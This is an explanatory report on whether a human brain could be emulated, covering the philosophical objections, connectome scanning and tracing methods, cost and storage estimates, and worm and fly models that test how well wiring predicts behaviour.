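Some philosophers would doubt that an emulation had a mind even if it passed every test. John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese sitting in a room and following English instructions to answer questions written in Chinese. People outside might think he understands the questions. Even if nothing in the room understands Chinese, the answers are still good, and an employer could use them.

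Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing a person's neurons one by one, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He thought if Searle were right, the person would keep speaking normally but stop meaning anything by the words. Schulman replies that if neurons are not black boxes, the procedure would slowly kill the brain. His reply concerns competence, because a dying brain would stop producing normal speech and observers would notice.

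Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation could do every task in a normal human job even if no strong metaphysical assumption is true. The claim that it would also have experiences depends on whether different physical materials can produce the same mental states. If consciousness affects behaviour in a way that a computer cannot reproduce, the emulation will perform worse than a person, and tests can reveal the difference. If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, its absence will not affect the work. Personal identity matters even less, because two copies of one engineer could both check a bridge design even though they could hardly both be the original person.

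Schulman also predicts that people could not control, improve or usefully apply an intelligence they had copied without understanding it. Yet employers train people while knowing very little about how their brains work. His point about improvement is stronger, since making an emulation cleverer than its donor could require much more understanding than teaching it a job.

Consciousness could still affect whether anyone builds an emulation. A government that believed emulations could suffer might forbid companies from copying them, deleting them or working them without rest, and investors might then decide that even a very capable one was not worth the money.

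## Whether a whole human brain can be scanned and traced

Biologists have mapped the complete wiring of a worm and of a fruit fly, but less than a millionth of a human brain. Mapping the rest would be an enormous job, but it is probably possible. Zanichelli and colleagues think that a mammal's wiring is hard to map, but that the work avoids the physical limits on recording a whole living brain, because technicians can spend years on dead tissue. The difficulty depends mostly on how fast microscopes can image the tissue and how much of the tracing people still have to check.

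### Preparing the tissue

Technicians preserve a laboratory animal's brain by pumping fixative chemicals through its blood vessels as the animal dies. A human donor would normally have died already, and brain tissue starts to decay soon after death, so a team would have to be ready to begin at once.

The technicians then cut the brain into pieces small enough for stains to soak into and machines to hold. Slabs about 1 mm thick give reliable results, but larger brains are harder to cut cleanly. The cuts sever many axons, and software later has to match their ends.

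For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes stand out. Some teams slice each piece into sections 30 to 100 nanometres (nm) thick and photograph them. Others photograph the surface of a block, remove a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and photograph the surface underneath. The best-known mouse sample, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex mapped by the MICrONS project, came to 25,000 slices, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. A human brain is about 1.2 million mm³, so cutting it into cubic-millimetre blocks and slicing them all in the same way would produce about 30 billion slices.

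Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of slicing it so finely. Technicians embed a section in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water, which swells the gel and pulls the tissue apart evenly. They can repeat the process with a second gel. One protocol starts with sections 50 to 70 thousandths of a millimetre thick and takes four to five days from fixing the tissue to imaging it. Twentyfold expansion in every direction would increase the tissue's volume 8,000-fold, turning a 1.2-litre human brain into nearly 10 cubic metres of gel.

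### Electron and expansion microscopy compared

The thinnest axons are about 50 nm wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nm. To follow axons and identify synapses, researchers want voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) that measure 10 to 20 nm along each side. Electron microscopes can do much better than that. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nm, but expansion improves on this roughly in proportion:

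effective resolution ≈ resolution of the microscope ÷ expansion factor

For years, images of expanded tissue weren't clear enough for researchers to trace every neuron in a sample. *Light-microscopy-based dense connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) presented LICONN, a method that makes this possible in small samples of mouse brain. It resolves details of about 20 nm across the image and 50 nm in depth. Google Research's *A new light on neural connections* explains that the team aligned the images and traced the cells with software built for electron microscopy, and that the results closely matched tracing by hand. The depth resolution is about the width of the thinnest axons, so those are probably the hardest to trace with LICONN.

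A major advantage of expansion is that it can show which molecules a synapse contains. Electron microscope images show a synapse's shape but very little about its molecules. With LICONN, researchers can attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins and see them in the same volume as the wiring. The team labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, from inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. They also labelled a protein found in gap junctions, channels about 2 nm wide that connect cells electrically. They then trained a network to predict the locations of some of the synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which could reduce the number of labels a larger project needs.

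Other expansion protocols can show about 20 proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that doing this across a whole mouse brain would require staining that is orders of magnitude faster, as well as better antibodies and analysis.

| | Electron microscopy with many beams | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Voxels of about 10 nm | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth |
| Voxels per second | 100–200 million, after downtime | About 17 million |
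| Tissue per microscope-year | Up to about 6 mm³ | About 1.3 mm³ |
| Molecular information | Very little | Labelled proteins |
| Equipment | $0.5–10 million per instrument | Standard light microscope |

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They can image 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but swapping samples and other interruptions reduce their average speed to well under half of that. Even with these interruptions, they image up to 12 times as many voxels per second as LICONN did. Each LICONN voxel has about 2.4 times the volume, so the microscopes cover only up to about five times as much tissue per second.

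X-ray imaging is a less developed alternative. X-rays can pass through several cubic millimetres of tissue, so the brain would need less slicing, but the work usually requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator with a long queue of users. The SYNAPSE consortium aims to image a whole human brain this way at a resolution of 300 nm, which is too coarse to follow thin axons.

### From images to neurons

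Software has to align the images before it can trace neurons through them. The best methods now leave genuine misalignments in as few as 0.06% of pairs of neighbouring images. An axon that crossed 50,000 images would still pass through about 30 misaligned pairs, although the software could follow it through some of them. Larger gaps occur where technicians cut the tissue into blocks. For a recent fly map, Google's engineers used a generative AI model to fill in these gaps, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. That makes later steps easier, but a model that invents plausible tissue could presumably also join the wrong axons.

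Tracing comes next, and a common tool for it is the flood-filling network, which starts at a point inside a cell and spreads outwards until it reaches the membrane. Its mistakes are splits, which break one neuron into several pieces, and merges, which join pieces of different neurons.

Even rare mistakes add up because axons are so long. If the software has a chance e of going wrong at each image, and an axon crosses n images, then:

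P(no mistake) = (1 − e)ⁿ

An axon 1 mm long crosses 50,000 images taken 20 nm apart. If the tracing software made one mistake per 100,000 images, it would trace about 61% of such axons correctly. It would almost never trace a 10 cm axon correctly, because an axon that long crosses five million images. To trace 61% of those correctly, the software could make only one mistake per 10 million images.

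People therefore have to proofread the tracing by scrolling through the images, joining the pieces that belong together and separating the ones that don't. According to the Asimov Press essay, proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. For a mouse pyramidal neuron, one of the main cell types in the cortex, proofreading the local branches alone takes about 40 hours. Outsourced proofreaders earn $10 an hour, so the direct cost is about $400 per pyramidal neuron.

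Software has already greatly reduced this work. The biologists who mapped the worm first tried to automate the tracing in the early 1970s, but their computer was far too weak, so they followed neurons across photographic prints with coloured pens. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), when it began planning a fly map, its researcher Gerry Rubin estimated that tracing the connections by hand would take 250 people 20 years. HHMI researchers and their partners have since finished a fly map.

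PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, is an attempt to do for mammals what earlier software did for flies. It first proposes many ways of assembling fragments into neurons. A second network, trained on thousands of reconstructions that people have verified, scores each result over a larger area for whether it has the branches, curves and proportions of a real neuron, and PATHFINDER rejects the implausible ones. Its developers reported in a preprint that this raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on one kind of high-quality electron microscope image. Zanichelli and colleagues say PATHFINDER would transform the economics only if others validate it and it works on different data.

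Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports that adding synthetic neurons to the training data made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate. The article also says people still need years to verify a map of a fly's brain.

Emulation's dependence on machine learning for tracing doesn't rule it out as a fallback, even though the fallback matters only if learned systems fall short of general AI. Learned systems could stall on long projects with unclear goals and still get better at following axons, because tracing is a narrow task with answers that people can check, and every neuron they correct becomes new training data.

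### Giving every neuron a label

Barcoding is meant to make neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers use harmless viruses to deliver genes for a set of marker proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. After the animal dies, they expand the tissue and stain the proteins a few at a time to read each cell's combination, or barcode. If a section goes missing, they can still match the two ends of an axon because both carry the same barcode.

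An early version, called Brainbow, produced roughly 100 distinguishable colours in 2007. That is far too few for a whole brain, but the number of codes doubles with each protein that can be either present or absent. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a code of 25 proteins:

2²⁵ ≈ 34 million codes

80 billion neurons ÷ 34 million codes ≈ 2,400 neurons per code

Thousands of neurons scattered around a human brain would therefore share each code, so software would also have to use their positions to tell them apart. It would be most likely to confuse two neurons that have the same code and form a synapse with each other. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million neurons, or one in 8,000, would form such a synapse, which compares well with the error rates of electron microscopy.

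The harder problem is getting the barcodes into the cells. One of the better viruses reaches only 5–20% of brain cells when researchers inject it into the blood. The proteins also spread unevenly, so the far end of an axon may seem to have a different code from the cell body. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, offered other laboratories a test version of its barcoding system, PRISM, which it hopes to use to map a whole mouse brain. Nobody has yet shown that PRISM works at that scale.

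Barcoding a human brain, unlike a mouse brain, would require a donor to agree to a virus treatment of the entire brain before death, because neurons can make the marker proteins only while they are alive. Barcoding could not be used on a brain that had already been preserved. A project that could not find a safe way to treat donors would have to rely on software such as PATHFINDER.

### What researchers have mapped so far

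The existing maps are complete and checked only for small animals. The maps of mammals cover tiny samples in which people have verified very few neurons.

| Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | About 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals |
| Adult female fly, brain | About 140,000 | Complete |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | More than 166,000 | Complete |
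| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons fully proofread |
| Human, about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | 104 neurons fully proofread |

The first worm map combined eight animals, which was possible because worms of the same species have nearly the same neurons. The female fly's brain, whose map was completed in 2024, is about the size of a poppy seed and contains 149 metres of wiring, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain*. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced a male map that also covers the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers can use it to follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that drive the muscles. In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, Januszewski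 and Jain (2026) count 11,691 types of neuron in the male map.

International Business Times reports more than 300 million connections in the male map, compared with 54.5 million in the female map. The male map has only about a fifth more neurons, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two teams detected and counted synapses. Even a finished connectome depends partly on the rules used by the software that produced it.

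Reports of the mouse sample also count different things. Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* reports that it has more than 200,000 cells, but many of these are not neurons. More than 150 scientists worked for seven years on the sample, which is 0.2% of a mouse brain.

For the human sample, Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007% of the brain in one place and 0.000001% in another. The volumes settle the matter:

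1 mm³ ÷ 1,200,000 mm³ ≈ 0.00008%

The higher figure is about right and is exact for a rather large brain of 1,400 cm³. The lower one implies a brain of 100 litres.

No complete synapse-level map of a mouse brain had appeared by early October 2026. Liu (2026), in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成*, describes a new map of the mouse's motor cortex, the area that controls voluntary movement. Researchers in Switzerland and the United States combined 547 experiments that traced where the area sends its signals, and divided the area into 16 parts. The map doesn't show which neuron connects to which.

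Connectome-seq maps the connections between neurons using genetic sequencing instead of imaging. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* explains that researchers give each neuron an RNA barcode, which special proteins carry to its synapses. They then isolate the synapses and sequence the paired barcodes. They have mapped more than 1,000 neurons in a circuit that connects two regions of the mouse brain, and hope to extend the method to the whole brain. It could be much cheaper than imaging, but it doesn't record the shapes of the cells, which a detailed neuron model would need.

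The next large step, already under way, is BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health that aims to scan around 10 mm³, or 2%, of a mouse brain.

### How long a human scan would take

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes, working around the clock, would need about four years, or 80 microscope-years, to scan a 500 mm³ mouse brain. Nobody has carried out this scan. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so at the same rate it would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

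LICONN would take longer at its present speed. The team imaged about 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours, and a year has 8,760 hours:

0.001 mm³ × 8,760 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1.3 mm³ per microscope-year

1,200,000 mm³ ÷ 1.3 mm³ ≈ 900,000 microscope-years

Even this is slightly generous, because it allows no time for repairs or for changing samples, as the electron microscope figure does.

LICONN's speed depends more on the microscope than on the method. The team used an ordinary spinning-disk microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no reason why others could not put the same tissue under something faster. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue and photograph all of it at once, are the obvious candidates. One existing design reads about 56 times as many voxels per second as LICONN did. If it could do so at LICONN's level of detail, the total would fall sharply:

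900,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years

Nobody has demonstrated this combination. The fast systems have imaged entire expanded mouse brains, but not finely enough to trace every neuron. Higher-resolution lenses generally cover a smaller area and can't focus as deep into the tissue, so improving the resolution might make the systems slower. Labelling more proteins would also take longer. If a project needed five rounds of staining and imaging, 16,000 microscope-years would become 80,000.

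Still, running 16,000 light microscopes for a year is a plausible industrial project. At an assumed price of $250,000 each, they would cost $4 billion. Buying enough electron microscopes would be much harder. A project would need 38,000 of them to finish in five years, and only a handful of facilities now have several of the fast ones. Each costs $0.5–10 million to buy and a similar amount to maintain, so the total would be between $38 billion and $760 billion.

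### Why the cost estimates differ

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a study of what it would take to map a mouse brain. The study estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, and the project would take up to 17 years. The Asimov Press essay, written less than three years later, says a complete map could take five years and cost $100 million.

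Most of the difference comes from proofreading. Dividing the Wellcome estimate by PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement gives $83–250 million. Adding the original cost of imaging brings the total to about $280–550 million, far below the 2023 estimate but still well above $100 million. Reducing the total further would also require cheaper imaging, perhaps using expansion microscopy and barcodes.

The essay's introduction gives the lower figure as $100 million, but a later passage puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions and each additional one in the tens of millions, because the first project would already have paid for the microscopes. The later estimate fits the arithmetic above better. The project's summary by Zanichelli and colleagues lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more, which is also easier to defend than a flat $100 million.

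The essay multiplies its $100 million estimate for a mouse brain by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first map of a human brain, and it puts each later map at tens of billions. A human brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but imaging costs depend on volume, which is 2,400 times greater. If imaging were the main expense, the mouse estimate would imply $240 billion for a human brain. The essay also suggests tens of billions for an entire human emulation, less than its figure for the first map alone. The lower figure is an optimistic guess about prices decades from now, while the $100 billion assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage.

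All these human estimates assume that proofreading will be almost fully automatic. The essay gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's work, then:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1,200,000 mm³ |
| Proofreading time | 7.4 million hours | 18 billion hours |
| Person-years, at 2,000 hours each | 3,700 | 9 million |
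| Cost at $10 an hour | $74 million | $180 billion |

PATHFINDER would make proofreading a mouse brain affordable for a large research programme if it worked as well everywhere as it did in the test. Proofreading a human brain would need perhaps a further hundredfold improvement, which would bring the cost down to about $1.8 billion. A project could also save money by leaving some errors uncorrected, but nobody knows how many wrong connections a brain model could contain and still work.

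Even by optimistic estimates, mapping a human brain would cost more than an ordinary research grant could cover. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine an alliance of governments, charities and companies on the scale of the Human Genome Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Such alliances usually form after smaller projects have succeeded, and nobody has yet finished the smaller project here, mapping a mouse brain.

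### Storing the images

At 10 nm resolution and two bytes per voxel, a scan of a mouse brain would take up about 1 exabyte, or a million terabytes. The Wellcome study's figure of 500 petabytes is half that, which is what one byte per voxel would give. A scan of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. As a rough check, the MICrONS sample takes up 1.6 petabytes, and scaling that up 1.2 million times to the size of a human brain gives 1.9 zettabytes.

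A human brain scan of 2.4 zettabytes would take up more than a tenth of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025, which was around 16 zettabytes. Compression makes it manageable. Researchers have shrunk electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the scan to about 19 exabytes. The largest data centres can hold several exabytes each, so the scan would fill a few of them, and backups would need two or three times as much space again.

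Moving the data is a similar problem. To finish the scan in a year, the microscopes would have to produce about 600 terabits per second, or about 5 after compression. Images in 30 colours would need about 140 terabits per second even when compressed. Google has moved data around inside its data centres at up to 13,000 terabits per second, so Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect bandwidth to stop a well-funded project if it processes the images close to the microscopes.

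These figures don't account for the risk that compression removes details an emulation needs. Researchers tested the 128-fold method by checking that they could still trace neurons, but tracing doesn't use some details that an emulation might need, such as the number of tiny packets of neurotransmitter at a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues think the first whole-brain projects will probably have to keep enough raw data to show these details, because nobody knows yet which ones matter.

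### One scan per brain

Every method that can show all of a brain's synapses destroys the brain, so a team that later realised it had left out an important protein could not start again with the same tissue. Technicians can sometimes stain and photograph slices again if they collected them on tape or silicon wafers, but an ion beam destroys each layer soon after the microscope has photographed it.

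A failed scan would be final for someone hoping to survive as an emulation. The fallback route doesn't require a particular person's brain, so a team could use another donor. But it could not patch a damaged region with tissue from someone else, because the severed axons on the two sides would not match. It would have to scan most of a second brain, which would cost tens of billions of dollars by the Asimov Press estimate. That is a strong reason to find out in mice which details a scan has to capture before anyone scans a person.

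## Whether a wiring diagram is enough to reproduce behaviour

Even a perfect connectome would not show what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Neuroscientists try to infer this from wiring, cell shapes and molecules, a task they call structure-to-function mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unsolved. Models built from wiring have predicted some of a fly's reflexes surprisingly well but have done much worse on the far smaller worm. Most models of either animal cannot learn.

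### What the map leaves out

Modellers usually estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, so they treat ten synapses as twice as strong as five. The actual strength also depends on how much transmitter each synapse releases and how many receptors the receiving cell has.

A wiring diagram may not show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters. Certain retinal cells, for example, release both GABA, which usually inhibits, and acetylcholine, which usually excites.

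A neuron's response also depends on its ion channels, pores in the membrane that let charged atoms through. Two neurons with the same shape and inputs can fire at different rates if they have different channels. Even if expansion microscopy labelled some of these channels, researchers would still have to learn what a given mixture of them does.

Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptides that adjust neural activity, can change how a whole circuit works without changing its wiring. Randi and colleagues give the example of the small group of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Its wiring contains several possible circuits, and neuromodulators strengthen some connections or select among these circuits. A modeller with only the wiring diagram could not tell which circuit was operating.

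A scan might capture the strength of a synapse at death, but not the plasticity rules by which it would have changed later.

### Simple and detailed models of a neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that still produces spikes. It adds up its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for an entire fly brain, with these equations:

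dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) ÷ T

dg/dt = −g ÷ τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, which rests at V_rest = −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input from other neurons. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage responds. τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades. When a connected neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two cells, upwards if the connection excites and downwards if it inhibits. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

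Solving the equations for a neuron at rest shows how it combines signals that arrive together:

| Neurons that fire | Change in g | Highest voltage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One excitatory neuron with 100 synapses | +27.5 mV | −47.7 mV | Stays silent |
| Two excitatory neurons with 100 synapses each | +55 mV | −45 mV, after about 4 milliseconds | Fires |
| The same two, plus an inhibitory neuron with 50 synapses | +41.25 mV | −45.5 mV | Stays silent |

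A single spike would need to arrive through about 162 synapses to make this neuron fire without other input. The calculation uses only synapse counts, signs (excitatory or inhibitory) and a few constants, so a modeller can run it on any connectome that comes with predicted neurotransmitters.

The main alternative dates from 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how spikes arise in the giant axon of a squid. Their equation tracks the currents that flow through different ion channels:

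C dV/dt = −G_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − G_K n⁴(V − E_K) − G_L(V − E_L) + I

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first three terms on the right are a sodium current, a potassium current and a leak. Each G is that current's maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. I is the current from synapses and neighbouring parts of the cell. m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each follows its own equation. Nobody has to specify a firing threshold, because the spike emerges when sodium channels open faster than potassium channels can respond.

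A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into segments and solves these equations for each one. Unlike a point neuron, it can represent how a signal arriving far out on a dendrite reaches the cell body later and weaker than one arriving nearby. A five-compartment version tracks at least 20 changing quantities, compared with two for the simple model.

The extra detail helps only if the model's parameters are accurate. The scan gives modellers the shape of every compartment, but they also need the density of each type of channel in it, and real neurons have many more channel types than the two in the equation. A detailed model with guessed densities may be less accurate than a simple one.

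### Why the worm's wiring has not produced a full emulation

Modellers have had the connectome of the worm C. elegans since 1986, and an ordinary laptop can run simple models of a nervous system that small. In 2011, volunteers started OpenWorm, an open-source project that aims to simulate the worm cell by cell. They have built a simulated body and software that converts the connectome into networks of model neurons, but nobody has turned these parts into a full emulation. A newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movements but cannot learn.

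Randi and colleagues measured how well the wiring predicts the spread of signals. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and contain a protein that glows when the cell is active. They held 113 worms still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others in the head responded. This gave them results for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

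Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to pass on a signal than neurons without one. However, many directly connected pairs showed no response, and some pairs responded strongly even though the wiring predicted almost no response.

The team then compared the measurements with a standard model that calculates how signals spread along every path in the connectome. The model's R² was below 0, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than using the average response every time. The researchers next fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the data, without adding connections that the connectome lacks. The fit improved but was still poor, so better estimates of synaptic strength alone would not have made this model accurate.

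Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay quiet. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way. Some of these signals took less than a second, so a modeller cannot treat them all as a slow background influence.

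The mutants' activity matched the wiring somewhat better than normal worms' activity did, but still not well, so neuropeptides explain only part of the mismatch. Some of the rest may come from the experiment and the model. The engineered worms crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less, and the model relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. Responses also varied from trial to trial, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Randi and colleagues add that drifting neuropeptides may especially suit such a small animal, because they might act more slowly or weakly in a mammal's larger brain.

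Modellers have therefore struggled with the worm mainly because they lack measurements. Randi and colleagues stimulated the worms' neurons and recorded how the signals spread. They predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better from this record than from the wiring, and researchers now test their models against it. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, researchers repeated the stimulation experiment in software on a core group of neurons that control movement. Without any stimulus, their model settled into a state that favoured crawling forwards, which agrees with an earlier finding about the worm's network. Researchers cannot make such a record for a human brain, so emulating one would require inferring the same information from a scan.

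### A whole fly brain with one fitted number

Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons in their fly model the same integrate-and-fire rule. They took the connections from a connectome, predicted each neuron's transmitter from its appearance in electron microscope images, and copied the other biological constants from earlier studies. They fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 mV so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

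Researchers tested the fly model on two reflexes: extending the proboscis to feed and cleaning the antennae. In the model, they could activate or silence any neuron and see whether the relevant motor or command neurons fired. In living flies, they used light to activate or silence neurons, then watched the fly's behaviour or recorded from its neurons. Of the 164 predictions they could check, 91% agreed with the experiments.

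More than half of those predictions came from one screen, in which researchers activated 106 cell types one at a time and checked whether the fly lifted its proboscis. Only 14 had this effect, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right 87% of the time. The connectome model was right for 101 of the 106, or 95%, and 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct. Its accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84%.

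The most convincing results were predictions that could not have been copied from earlier work. Researchers had thought that one class of taste neuron, Ir94e, attracted flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from drinking a strong sugar solution. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The fly's grooming circuit was another good test of the model. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would reliably activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this, although the direct synapse counts alone might suggest that both groups would. In the model, the other group also activated three inhibitory neurons that cancelled its effect, but nobody had yet tested this explanation in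 flies.

The model failed to predict that activating Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, makes a fly extend its proboscis. Phantom may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but all neurons in the model are silent until excited, so Phantom had no activity to suppress. The model also missed the role of another cell type, Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, feeding fell as it had when they silenced the cell, so Usnea probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

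Changing the fitted strength by 30% in either direction reduced overall accuracy only to 85% or 88%. Errors in whether a connection excites or inhibits were more serious. About a quarter of the fly's neurons use glutamate, which can do either, but the model assumes that it always inhibits. When the researchers made it excite instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

The feeding and grooming circuits are short paths from known sensory neurons to known motor or command neurons, and each simulated trial lasted one second. The study is strong evidence that wiring and transmitters can be used to identify which neurons take part in a reflex, but much weaker evidence that a model built from them could reproduce a whole fly's normal behaviour for hours. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong, and they expect it to do badly in circuits that depend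 heavily on neuromodulation or constant background inhibition.

### Training the values that the wiring lacks

Modellers can also find the missing values by training, as in machine learning. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They fixed the wiring of 45,669 neurons of 64 types and left 734 values to be trained, most of them the strength of a single synapse between two cell types. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million values.

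They then fed video into the network and adjusted the unknown values until a small decoder could estimate the scene's motion from the network's activity. The decoder received only one instant of activity at a time, so the fly network itself had to detect motion.

The researchers trained 50 networks from different starting values. They used no recordings of real neurons in training, so they could test the networks against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming. They also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the fly's main motion detectors.

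The networks needed both the correct wiring and training to predict neural activity well. Networks with the correct wiring but random values still predicted responses to brightness, but not the direction of motion that each detector prefers. Trained networks given only the connections between cell types, without the detailed connections between individual neurons, predicted neural activity poorly.

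A modeller who judged networks only by performance could easily choose one that worked in the wrong way. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. The networks that reproduced this had an average error of 5.297 on the video task, while those in which T4c preferred downward motion had an error of 5.316, less than 0.4% worse. One biological measurement helped a great deal, because keeping only the networks with the correct T4c preference also left the correct behaviour in two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

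To find out when this approach is likely to work, the team built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, hid their internal values and tried to recover the neurons' activity from the wiring and the task. When neurons had 10% of the possible connections, the recovered activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the original. With 80% of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. This is encouraging for emulation because a human neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the brain's other neurons. However, these networks were far simpler than a brain and had no feedback loops.

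Researchers can sometimes infer what neurons do from their wiring, without training a model. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) uses connections alone to predict that six cell types in the fly's visual system help it recognise shapes by responding to the orientation of what it sees. Experimenters can test this by recording from those cells.

Training would be much harder to use for a whole human brain, because nobody can score everything a brain does the way engineers can score motion detection. If learned systems stalled for lack of such a score, an emulation that relied on training for its missing values might stall too. Even so, a human connectome would leave far fewer values to learn than an ordinary network has for the same number of neurons. The more of those values researchers can measure, the less the emulation depends on training,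 which has already failed in the fallback scenario.

### Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring

Modellers test whether the wiring matters by comparing the real connectome with a scrambled one. In Shiu and colleagues' model, sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths and in only one of 100 with shuffled ones. This comparison is biased towards the real connectome because the researchers had chosen the effect of a synapse so that the real wiring would produce this response. Their predictions about other neurons are therefore better evidence that the wiring matters.

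In a November 2026 preprint, Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, calculated how misleading such comparisons can be. Suppose that two wirings perform equally well on average, and a modeller keeps only the settings at which the real one performs well. If the scores follow a bell curve, the real wiring will still appear better by:

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

σ measures how much the scores vary, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ increases as the modeller becomes more selective. For scores between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and a modeller who keeps the better half of the settings, λ is about 0.8. The real wiring would then appear four percentage points better when there was no difference at all.

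Liu compared real and scrambled wiring in models of three fly circuits. One was the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate odours with rewards and punishments. The table shows how much better the model with real wiring did at remembering 60 odours, under three ways of choosing the unmeasured settings.

| Wiring in question | Settings tuned on the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Each tuned separately within biologically realistic limits |
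|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Outputs of Kenyon cells, which represent odours | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The benefit of separate dopamine pathways held up in every comparison, as did the importance of the wiring in the fly's internal compass. The apparent benefit of the Kenyon cells' real outputs did not hold up in every comparison, because it depended on how many of the active cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests the share is about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring failed to learn. Real flies do learn, so Liu concludes that the model was missing something.

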